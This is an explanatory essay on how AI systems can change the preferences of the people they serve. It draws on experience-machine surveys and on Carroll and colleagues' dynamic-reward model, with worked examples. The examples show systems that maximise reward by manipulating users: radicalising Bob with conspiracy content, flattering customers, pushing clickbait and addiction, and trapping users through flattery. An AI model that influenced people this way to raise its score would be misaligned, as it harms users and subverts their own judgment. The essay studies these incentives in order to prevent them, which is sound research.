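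*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tried to remove the bias from both sides. It asked students what would be best for a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Boris had enjoyed his time in the machine far more. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) used the same story but made the two lives equally happy. The survey in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) asked people about using a machine themselves, and told one group that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

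| Choice | People asked | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Leave a machine for a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Leave a machine for a millionaire's life in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, who enjoys the machine far more | Students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 people online | 10% |
| Enter a machine oneself | 140 people online | 42% |
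| Enter a machine oneself when family and friends have already entered theirs | 101 people online | 68% |

The prison result is weak evidence about status quo bias, because anyone who cares at all about pleasure has a reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more informative. Real life there was presumably very pleasant, so people who valued either pleasure or reality had a reason to leave the machine, yet half stayed. They may have been attached to the life they knew, or to the people in it. Weijers's later results suggest that relationships matter a great deal, because support for the machine rose by 26 percentage points when participants' families and friends had already gone.

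Weijers also broke down the 40-point difference between Nozick's machine and Boris's. About 16 points came from removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from Boris's divided past. So status quo bias is probably real, but on these figures it explains only part of the reluctance.

Rowland's result is the best evidence that reality matters to people at all. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose the real one for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But indifferent participants should have split about evenly between the two answers, and when Rowland asked people to explain their choice, only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that Boris didn't have to give up any happiness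 for the real life. Someone who cared only slightly about reality, or was merely unsure whether hedonism is true, would choose it too. The surveys are consistent with each other if most people care about reality to some extent but many would give it up for a much happier life.

Philosophers are more opposed to plugging in. In a survey that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter Nozick's machine. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence that training doesn't protect philosophers from bias, so this result counts for less than it otherwise would.

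None of these surveys asked about the desire machine, and Forrester relies on his readers sharing his reaction, which they may not. Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,128 people to rate how well various imaginary lives were going, on a scale from 1 to 7. Lives that were happy but lacked what the person wanted scored 5.57 on average, while unhappy lives in which the person had what they wanted scored 3.71. Happy lives with few achievements scored 5.02. The desire machine's user is happy and has everything they want, so ordinary people might well rate that life highly, though perhaps less so once they heard about the surgery.

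### Accepting the machines

Some philosophers accept that plugging in could be good for a person. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that nothing can benefit or harm anyone unless it affects their experience. Such a hedonist can say that people refuse to plug in because they fear the technology or feel responsible for others, though Nozick asked them to set such worries aside. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again attributes much of the reluctance to status quo bias, along with risk aversion, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

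Forrester recognizes that desire theorists could respond the same way and accept the desire machine. They could attribute the reaction against it to the user's lethargy, which is unattractive in anyone, and point out that people often do well to want what they already have. Since Forrester's machine makes the user passive as well as changing their desires, people could be reacting to either.

The post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a case that helps to separate the two. The philosopher Richard Arneson can take a pill that changes what he cares about. Nobody deceives him, and afterwards he will have accurate beliefs about his life. He need not become passive, and he will be better off by every subjective measure, including how far he gets what he wants. Anyone who still thinks he should refuse must be objecting to the loss of what he cares about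 now, and so must give some weight to his current desires.

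## A formal model of preferences that a system can influence

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state of the world. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The system's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over its horizon.

Such a process has a single reward function that never changes, so it cannot represent an Alice who wants salads in March and burgers in June. Carroll and colleagues, in work they presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, give the person a separate reward function for each cognitive state. They call the result a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

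- **S** is the set of states of the world outside the person, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- **Θ** (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single one is written θ.
- **A** is the set of actions the system can take.
- **T** is the transition function. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a in world state s and the person is in θ.
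- **R** is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. R(θ; s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives, when in state θ, to a step in which action a takes the world from s to s′.

The model represents influence through T, which lets the system's action affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the world. Each reward function scores every possible step, including those that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice's March and June reward functions each score both her salads in March and her burgers in June. When the two functions score the same meal differently, the model keeps both scores.

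Carroll and colleagues take the scores to be those the best available reward-learning method would produce if developers applied it to the person in that state. These scores also reflect hunger, moods and biases. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will give a second breakfast a low score, and a modeller who doesn't want to count this as a change of reward has to describe fullness as part of the world instead. They assume that the system's designers know every reward function and how the person moves between them. Real developers know far less, but any problem that remains under this assumption isn't caused by a lack of data.

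### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is in an "influenced" state at the next step. If it does nothing, he is in his "natural" state at the next step, even if he was influenced before. He starts out natural, and the world outside him never changes. The two states score the system's actions as follows:

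| Bob's state when he gives the score | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

The best policy is always to do nothing by natural Bob's scores, and always to show the content by influenced Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the reward functions of all the cognitive states the person could reach. Bob's example is ambiguous in this sense, but it might not be if influenced Bob also disliked the content, because doing nothing could then be best by both sets of scores.

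Since Bob's case is ambiguous, developers have to choose whose scores count. Two of the possible objectives are:

real-time reward = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

final reward = Σ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Both sums run over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1, where H is the horizon. Real-time reward scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step, θₜ. Final reward scores every step by the state the person is in after the last one, θ_H. When chance plays a part, the system maximizes the expected value of the sum. (Carroll and colleagues also compare six other objectives, which use other selves' scores or restrict what the system may do.)

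Training a recommender system by reinforcement learning comes close to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to optimizing final reward. Both comparisons hold only under idealized assumptions, such as that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes and that people in the same state change in the same way.

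The table gives the totals for Bob under both objectives. Policies that mix the two actions never achieve a higher total than the better of the two policies shown.

| Horizon | Real-time reward: always do nothing | Real-time reward: always show content | Final reward: always do nothing | Final reward: always show content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | 200 |
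| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, natural Bob scores the first piece of content at −100, and influenced Bob scores every later piece at +100. Over H steps, showing the content yields a total reward of 100(H − 2) and doing nothing yields 10H, so influencing Bob yields more when H is at least 3. For H = 10, the totals are 800 and 100.

Under final reward, the system has an incentive to influence Bob even if it acts for only one step. It shows him a single piece of content, he becomes influenced, and he then scores that same step at +100. Natural Bob's −100 doesn't count, because final reward uses only the preferences Bob ends up with. Shortening the horizon therefore can't remove the incentive.

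### Measuring influence against doing nothing

People change even when no system is acting on them, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, written π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person would go through under this policy:

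natural reward evolution = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution, and an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy does so. In Bob's example, real-time reward creates one from a horizon of 3, and final reward creates one at every horizon. (The formal definition stops the sequence just before the state that the last action produces. That state has to count too if a horizon of 1 is to allow any influence.)

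The definition is narrower than it may look because it requires every best policy to influence the person's preferences. When Priya's flat-hunting assistant lost no points for the time it took, searching for a flat with a garden and talking her out of wanting one earned the same total. If searching left her preferences unchanged, it was a best policy that didn't influence her, so the objective created no influence incentive. Training could still have produced an assistant that talked her out of wanting a garden, because the objective didn't favour searching.

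In another way the definition is very broad, because any difference from the baseline counts, whether large or small, good or bad. A tutor who teaches a child fractions is influencing the child. If Bob would otherwise have lost interest in conspiracy theories over the summer, content that holds his interest until September also influences him, even though surveys in May and September would show no change.

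### Why a long enough horizon favours the change

Bob's numbers were chosen to make a point, and one might suspect that influence pays only in such examples. The earlier result that a long enough horizon favours changing a person, if the changed person yields a higher average reward, is more general. Carroll and colleagues prove it for real-time reward in any DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions:

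- The person has only two cognitive states, θ_old, in which they start, and θ_new.
- Nothing happens by chance, and the person moves to θ_new only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach.
- The person can never go back to θ_old.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world, and s\* the state of the world just after the person has changed. Theorem 1 states that if there is a policy π and a number ε > 0 such that

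r̄(π, s\*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The reason is that what the system gives up to make the change is fixed, while the gain keeps growing. Let g be the best long-run average the system can earn without changing the person. Without the change, it can earn at most gH + c over H steps, where c is fixed. With the change, it can earn at least (g + ε)H − d, where d is fixed and covers whatever it gave up on the way. The second total is larger once H exceeds (c + d)/ε.

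Suppose a system gets 5 points a step from a person as they are. It could get 6 a step after changing them, but would get nothing during the three steps the change takes. Over a horizon of H steps, it gets 5H points by leaving the person alone and 6(H − 3) by changing them, so changing them gives the higher total when H is above 18. If the changed person yielded only 5.1 points a step, H would have to be above 153. A feed that shows someone 50 posts a day, with each post counted as a step, passes 153 steps on the fourth day, so even a very small advantage can be enough if the horizon covers a few days of use.

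The theorem applies only when one option has a higher long-run average reward. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which changing the person earns 1 point at every step, while leaving them alone earns a small first reward, say 0.5, and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Both options average 1 in the long run, but the one with the higher total reward keeps switching. Changing the person is ahead by 1 to 0.5 after one step, behind by 2 to 2.5 after two, and ahead by 3 to 2.5 after three, and the lead alternates this way forever.

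Theorem 1 doesn't strictly cover Bob either, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. It would cover him if his conversion were permanent, since he would then yield an average of 100 a step instead of 10. The theorem also covers welcome changes. A child who has learned to read may get far more out of a library app than one who hasn't, and a long horizon then gives the app an incentive to teach reading. The theorem doesn't establish how often real people have a second state that yields more and from which they don't return. It also doesn't show that short horizons are safe.

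### What the horizon does

The length of the horizon affects influence in three ways. It limits what influence is possible, because a system trained on four-step runs cannot learn a five-step plan. It determines whether influence raises total reward, because later gains need time to make up for early losses. It also determines whether late losses count at all.

An abstract example from Carroll and colleagues shows all three effects. We can picture it as a service that talks someone into a craze. The service must choose one course at the start and stick to it. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Pushing the craze loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, and the person takes it up only after the second. The craze then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7 and so on, and eventually loses points because the person is sick of it.

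| Horizon | Total from leaving the person alone | Total from pushing the craze | Better for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Leave alone (one step can't change the person) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Push |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Push |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Push |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave alone |

Developers who found this service pushing the craze at a horizon of 10 could stop it by cutting the horizon to 5 or raising it to 16. They would need to know a lot about the craze to see that raising the horizon to 12 wouldn't stop it.

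A system can also influence a person's preferences without persuasion, by changing their surroundings. Carroll and colleagues adapt the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter. In their version, the person comes to like whichever job they do. A person who likes only carrying soups gets 1 point of enjoyment from each soup, while one who likes only handling onions gets 3, because each soup takes three onions. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore gains by blocking the plates until the person gives up and starts handling onions. The example ignores the time this wastes. A finished soup is worth 25 points, so if blocking made the pair lose even one soup, it would take more than a dozen soups, at 2 extra points each, to make up the loss. In a short game, the robot would do better not to block the plates.

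So far, a short enough horizon has removed the incentive whenever the objective was real-time reward. The clickbait recommender described earlier is an exception, because a short horizon leaves out the later drop in the user's scores. In an invented example, a trusting user scores ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8, and a user disillusioned by clickbait scores everything at 1 from then on. With a horizon of 1, the recommender shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. With a horizon of 2, it shows news first, because news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9.

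If the horizon is a fixed period, the longer-sighted recommender still shows clickbait at the last step, because there is no later step for the clickbait to make worse. If the recommender instead looks two steps ahead afresh before each action, it never reaches a last step and shows news every time. "A horizon of 2" can therefore describe two systems that treat the user differently, and developers need to know which one they have built.

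According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to counter clickbait. But they point out that a longer horizon can bring in other kinds of influence. Getting someone addicted takes many steps, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead can't plan it, while one that plans a hundred steps ahead might learn to do it if it increases its reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's recommenders discover such harmful strategies.

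It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is really looking. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Each choice looks short-sighted, since the system picks one video and plans nothing further. But the watch time it predicts depends on what it will recommend later in the session. Once developers retrain the predictor on data from the new recommender, the predictions reflect the new recommendations, the choices improve again, and so on. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle amounts to a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. With accurate enough predictions it ends at the policy that is best for the whole session. Real predictions are far from perfect and users' habits shift, so the process may never get that far. Still, the horizon that matters is the one built into the measure of success,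 and "one video at a time" can describe a system that in effect optimizes an evening. (Other methods hide the future from the learner on purpose, such as the one in *MONA* (2025), which removes the incentive to control later states and rewards.)

### Adding up scores from different states

Real-time reward adds natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's +100 as if both used the same scale. A defender of the objective can accept the shared scale and argue that influencing Bob is best if the numbers are right. On this view, if Bob minded as much as we imagine, he would have given the first step a lower score.

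With a ten-step horizon, natural Bob would have to score the first piece of content below −800 to make doing nothing the better policy, and with a hundred-step horizon, below −8,900. He would be choosing the score to get the policy he prefers rather than to report how bad the step is. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, natural Bob would then have to lower his further, and the scores would never settle. Carroll and colleagues use this to argue that letting each self adjust its scores can't fix the objective.

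In another of their examples, which we can tell as a story about flattery, the two selves don't disagree. In an ordinary mood, a customer scores plain service at 5 and flattery at 0. Flattery puts the customer in a generous mood for the next step, in which they score plain service at 25 and flattery at 20. Plain service returns them to the ordinary mood. The customer prefers plain service by 5 points in both moods, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous, and always giving plain service is best by both reward functions. Over three steps, that earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 in real-time reward. Flattering twice and then giving plain service earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a system that maximizes real-time reward flatters the customer despite their preference.

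Final reward does no better here. If the system gives plain service twice and flatters at the end, the customer looks back in a generous mood and scores the three steps 25, 25 and 20, for a total of 70.

One could stop both by taking 20 points off every score given in a generous mood. The customer's choices provide no evidence for or against this correction, because the customer prefers plain service in each mood, and adding or removing 20 points from every score in a mood doesn't change that preference. To justify or reject the correction, someone has to decide whether the flattered customer's life is going 20 points better. Carroll and colleagues would side with the customer, who prefers plain service in either mood. Someone who thinks the scores measure happiness might reasonably disagree.

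### The same numbers with another story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. But a nudge energizes her, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, even when she is evaluating what the trainer should do when she is tired.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, so the two are mathematically identical. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no objective that uses only the contents of the DR-MDP can produce both results. Maximizing real-time reward over three or more steps nudges Diana but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an objective that protects Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

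The model leaves out important differences between the cases. Bob ends up believing things that are false, while Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted to be pushed. A tired person also probably minds a nudge less than Bob minds becoming a conspiracy theorist. But developers who collect ratings may not see these differences. If the lowest rating is one star, Bob and Diana will both give one star at first and five stars later. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with all sorts of people and requests.

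The paper notes that the reward functions in a DR-MDP score what the system does in the world but cannot score a move from one cognitive state to another. Bob therefore can't object directly to becoming a conspiracy theorist. He can only give a low score to the action that makes him one, and later scores outweigh it.

### What would "doing nothing" be?

The definition of influence relies on an inaction policy, and for many systems it isn't clear what that would be. A recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show news by default, but they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

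The choice of baseline determines which recommender has an influence incentive, even though neither system's behaviour changes. If the baseline is news, the short-sighted recommender has one, because its clickbait disillusions people who would otherwise have kept trusting the site. If the baseline is clickbait, users would have become disillusioned anyway, so the short-sighted recommender has no influence incentive. The recommender that shows news now has one, because it keeps users trusting the site when they would otherwise have stopped.

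The same difficulty arises for Alice's assistant. If it never answered her, she would presumably ask a friend or another assistant, and her views about food would depend on which she chose. We could instead compare the assistant with a cookbook or with the previous year's version, but each comparison would give a different amount of influence. Carroll and colleagues still think the baseline is useful for theory, and suggest extra caution where doing nothing is especially hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it applies to most of the systems people talk to every day.

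The baseline also has no special claim to be good. Diana's natural evolution is to stay on the couch.

### Could an ordinary model do the same job?

A reader who knows reinforcement learning may wonder why a new model is needed. An ordinary Markov decision process could include Bob's cognitive state in the state of the world, like the weather, and use a single reward function that depends on it.

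That function must assign one number to the situation "Bob is natural and the system shows him conspiracy content", but natural Bob scores it −100 and influenced Bob, looking back at the same step, scores it +100. Most people would probably choose −100, since that is the score Bob gives at the time. That choice amounts to using real-time reward, under which the system will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

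Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has made any of these choices, an ordinary MDP can represent it. The construction stores the full interaction history in the state and gives the chosen total as reward at the end, so the same policies are best in both models. For real-time reward, storing the current cognitive state is enough. The DR-MDP adds no power in this sense, but it lets a modeler write down both of Bob's scores for the same step before anyone has decided which one the system should maximize.

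## Whose preferences to count: the earlier self, the later self or another

Under either real-time reward or final reward, a system can score higher by turning natural Bob into the Bob who approves of conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues examine six other objectives, each of which could plausibly do better.

### Keeping to the preferences the person started with

*Initial reward* takes every score from the person as they were at the start:

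initial reward = sum, over all steps, of the score that the starting self gives the step

Under initial reward, Natural Bob's score of −100 for the content stands however much he might come to enjoy it, so the system leaves him alone at every horizon. In an early proposal of this kind, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that an AI should judge future outcomes by the values people hold now, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Developers approximate initial reward when they learn a model of what someone likes and keep it fixed while training a system against it.

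The main drawback of counting the earlier self's preferences is *lock-in*, where the system holds a person to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers record his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to show him conspiracy content at every step. If he lost his taste for it, the system would keep showing it and so change him back. Carroll and colleagues give the more realistic case of a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if the user was bound to question them later.

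In these cases the system preserves the person's preferences only as a by-product of supplying what they first asked for. It can also gain by protecting the preferences themselves, because people act on what they want. In the version of *Overcooked* where people come to like whichever job they do, suppose a player at first likes only carrying soups. Putting a single onion in a pot would move them halfway towards liking the onion job, and they would then carry fewer soups, which their starting self enjoys. The robot therefore has an incentive to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when that would help the pair's score.

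Recording people's preferences again every month won't prevent lock-in, because a person whom the system has held in place will repeat the old preferences. Frequent updates also give the system an incentive to keep preferences from changing. Suppose an assistant plans on Monday according to what Alice wants that day, but can predict that on Tuesday it will follow Tuesday's wishes. Monday's plan then goes best if Alice wants the same things on Tuesday, so the assistant gains by keeping her from changing her mind overnight.

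### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues show, with a case adapted from Parfit, that even optimizing initial reward can change the preferences people started with. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he takes up the life of a poet, he will come to dislike it and score each further step of it at −10.

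Under initial reward, only the ambitious Derek's scores count, so the assistant's best policy is to get him to write poetry and keep him writing. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step of a poet's life at +10 and each step of his present life at 0. Over ten steps, the assistant earns 100 points by making him a poet. If Derek instead scored each step as he lived it, the total would be 10 − 90 = −80, because he would score the first step at +10, while still ambitious, and each of the other nine at −10. Each further step adds 10 to the assistant's total and subtracts 10 from Derek's. With other numbers, the harm could be arbitrarily large, since nothing the unhappy Derek feels affects the objective.

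The assistant pushes Derek away from his starting preferences because they rank highest an outcome in which he no longer has them. Another example from the paper works the same way. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he scores his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. The starting Charlie scores that at 0, the best he could hope for, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

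The assistant may not wrong Derek by getting him started. A person may sincerely prefer an unhappy life in poetry to a pleasant one without it, and a friend who refused to help him might be patronizing. But initial reward also requires the assistant to keep urging Derek on after he has wanted to stop for years, which is much harder to defend.

### Following the changes that would have happened anyway

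People change without any help from AI, and *natural-shifts reward* lets the scores change with them:

natural-shifts reward = sum, over all steps, of the average score from the selves the person might have been at that step without the system, weighted by how likely each was

Suppose that without her assistant, Alice would have a 75% chance of still being strict about her health in June and a 25% chance of having relaxed. Strict Alice scores a salad at 8 and a burger at 1, while relaxed Alice scores them at 2 and 9. The salad's average is 6.5 and the burger's is 3, so the assistant serves salad. The assistant can't change these averages by soothing her worries, because they depend only on how she would have developed without it.

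Natural-shifts reward doesn't help Derek. Left to himself he never takes up poetry, so he stays ambitious at every step and the result is the same as with initial reward. Natural-shifts reward can also make a system serve preferences that a person no longer has. If the assistant finds Alice a cookery course that transforms her tastes, it still has to score her meals by the tastes she would have had without the course.

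*Constrained real-time reward* rules out influence directly:

constrained real-time reward = real-time reward, maximized only over policies that leave every course of change in the person exactly as likely as it would be without the system

This objective is appealing because real-time reward seems sensible to maximize once the system can't raise it by changing people. It requires the assistant to leave Derek alone. But it also forbids a tutor from teaching a child fractions if the child wouldn't have learned them anyway. And if Bob was going to turn to conspiracy theories by himself, the system has to let him, because preventing the change would also be influence. Carroll and colleagues list the best policies under each objective for five examples, and in all five this objective selects the policy they treat as inaction.

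### Looking one step ahead, or to a wiser self

A developer can also use *myopic reward*, which counts only the score that the present self gives the present step. This protects natural Bob, who would score the content at −100 straight away, but a Bob who has already been influenced keeps receiving it. It doesn't protect Derek, whose regret comes later. Another drawback is that an AI tutor whose objective leaves out the student's later understanding has no reason to set a hard exercise today.

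*Privileged reward* instead picks out one self as the right judge:

privileged reward = sum, over all steps, of the score that the chosen self gives the step

The choice looks easy in small examples, where most people would pick natural Bob and perhaps the energized Diana, but it is much harder for a system that affects millions of users' hobbies, holidays and politics. One could try to avoid favouring any of a person's actual selves by choosing an idealized one. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be.

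Nobody can ask such a self what it prefers, so developers would have to infer its preferences from what real people say and do. That requires separating people's preferences from their mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that this is impossible in general without assumptions about how people err. Even if developers chose the right self, the assistant could still lead the person away from that self's preferences. If the ambitious Derek is the right judge, his assistant should still make him a poet, even though he would then hate poetry.

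### Giving every self a veto

The objectives so far can all leave some version of the person worse off, by that version's own scores, than if the system had never existed. Carroll and colleagues propose *Pareto unambiguous desirability*, or ParetoUD, to prevent this. A policy has to meet two conditions:

- Every self the person could become gives the policy at least as high an expected total as it gives to doing nothing.
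- No other policy that passes this test is better by one self's scores and at least as good by all the others'.

ParetoUD allows some influence. If every version of Priya, whatever she has come to want, would prefer the flat with a garden to her present one, the assistant may find it for her even if living there changes her.

But often inaction is the only policy that passes. Each piece of conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so he blocks any policy that consists of showing it. In general, if even one reachable self prefers inaction to everything else the system can do, the system can do nothing. The tired Diana blocks every nudge, and a child who would rather keep playing can block the fractions lesson, even if the child would later be glad to have had it.

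The word "reachable" makes the test stricter than it sounds, because a self counts if any policy could produce it, even a policy that no one would ever use. If an assistant is persuasive enough to convince Alice that salad is poisonous, the version of Alice who believes this can veto her salads. Making a system more persuasive can therefore reduce what it is allowed to do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a system that can only show Bob conspiracy theories, but not for a tutor.

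ParetoUD can also be too permissive, because it compares totals, and the benefits of an assistant's other services can outweigh some harmful influence. Suppose the same system can book Bob a flight he needs, and both Bobs rate this 150 points above inaction. The system could then book the flight and show him one piece of conspiracy content. Natural Bob's total would be 150 − 110 = 40 points above inaction, and influenced Bob's would be 150 + 200 = 350 above it. Booking the flight alone is better for natural Bob and worse for influenced Bob, so neither policy is better for both, and ParetoUD permits either one.

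Charlie's case shows another gap. Carroll and colleagues report that ParetoUD selects a policy of frightening him into aiming for three units, which they mark as hard to assess. Each of his selves would rather he drank two units than one. The anxious self suffers the same anxiety whatever he drinks, so the anxiety doesn't affect how that self compares the two amounts, and no self can evaluate the change from calm to anxious.

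The table gives the behaviour that each objective selects in three of the examples, with Diana starting out tired.

| Objective | Derek | News site | Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her on the couch | Lock-in |
| Natural-shifts reward | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her on the couch | Ignores improvements the system helped to bring about |
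| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her on the couch | Forbids welcome influence |
| Myopic reward | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her on the couch | Ignores later costs and benefits |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Someone has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her on the couch | One self can block help |

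A system that maximizes initial reward will choose clickbait however far ahead it plans. It scores every step by the preferences the user had while still trusting the site, so the user's later disillusionment never lowers the total.

### Economists on wants that producers create

Economists faced a similar question about advertising long before recommender systems existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that if firms create the wants their products satisfy, satisfying those wants is poor evidence that production makes people better off. He imagined demons that give a man a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware each morning. If the man's efforts to get these goods also stirred up the demons, he might do better to get rid of the demons than to make more goods.

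Friedrich Hayek argued in 1961 that nearly all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Hardly anyone would want novels if no one had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. He added that producers compete to influence people's tastes, so no single producer determines them. By the same reasoning as with novels, a want isn't bad just because an AI system produced it. His point about competition applies less well to AI, because an advertiser competes with many others, whereas a single assistant may talk to the same person every day and adjust what it says based on their replies.

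Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman asked in 1978 whether to judge advertising by people's tastes before it or after it. In their models, firms with market power advertise too much by either standard if advertising raises prices.

Suppose a firm sells 100 bottles of scent and has already chosen the most profitable amount of advertising. A little more advertising would barely change its profit, because the extra revenue would only just cover the extra cost. But if it raises the price by 2 pence a bottle, the people who were buying anyway pay £2 more in total for the same scent. If we judge the scent by the same tastes before and after the advertising, whether old or new, its added glamour doesn't count as a gain, so overall welfare falls. Judged by the old tastes, welfare falls further, because the advertising also leads people to buy scent they wouldn't have thought worth the price.

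Dixit and Norman could recommend slightly less advertising without deciding whether people's tastes before or after advertising were the right ones, because a small cut was an improvement by both standards. ParetoUD requires the same kind of agreement, but among every self a person could become rather than just two.

### Weighing the selves against each other

When a person's earlier and later selves disagree, one could weigh their preferences instead of giving each self a veto. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes one such approach, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of the person's past, present and expected future selves.

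This gives a definite answer for Bob once someone has set the weights. If natural Bob's weight is w and influenced Bob's is 1 − w, doing nothing scores 110w − 100 per step and showing the content scores 100 − 200w. Doing nothing is better when w is above about 0.65. Since Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, her trainer should nudge her only if her tired self has a weight below 0.65. Anyone who wants to protect Bob but nudge Diana has to give their starting selves different weights, for a reason that the scores don't provide.

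The system must also be unable to influence the weights. Giving equal weight to the self at each step, which may seem fair, lets the system shift the total by changing Bob's preferences. Over ten steps, a system that always shows Bob the content creates nine influenced Bobs, who together outweigh the one natural Bob. Pettigrew was writing about people choosing for themselves, who rarely have this much power over how many of their selves hold a given preference.

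### What a pull towards the past does to a population

Initial reward affects one person at a time. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model what might happen if everyone had an assistant that drew them back towards their past values. They simulate 1,000 users, each paired with an assistant. Each user's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, and another point represents the values that best suit current conditions. The second point drifts slowly and sometimes jumps, and users do better the closer their values are to it.

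At each step, users explore a little at random, move towards their neighbours' values and learn from their surroundings. The assistant also pulls them towards its record of their values, which it updates at each step but which always lags behind. The study calls the strength of this pull *alignment strength*, though it measures influence. Because the record keeps updating, this arrangement ties users to their earlier values less strictly than initial reward, which never updates.

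For a single user in steadily drifting conditions, the equations give a simple result:

user's lag, in steps = (1 + α/λ) / w

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and w is how fast the user learns from their surroundings. With the study's default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user lags 40 steps behind current conditions, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps.

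Users get little warning of this, because the assistant's record stays only 10 steps behind them. A stronger pull doesn't widen that gap, since the two fall behind together. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches their own values, so at the default rate of drift they would keep using it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and show that flattery makes it harder to escape by hiding the remaining mismatch.

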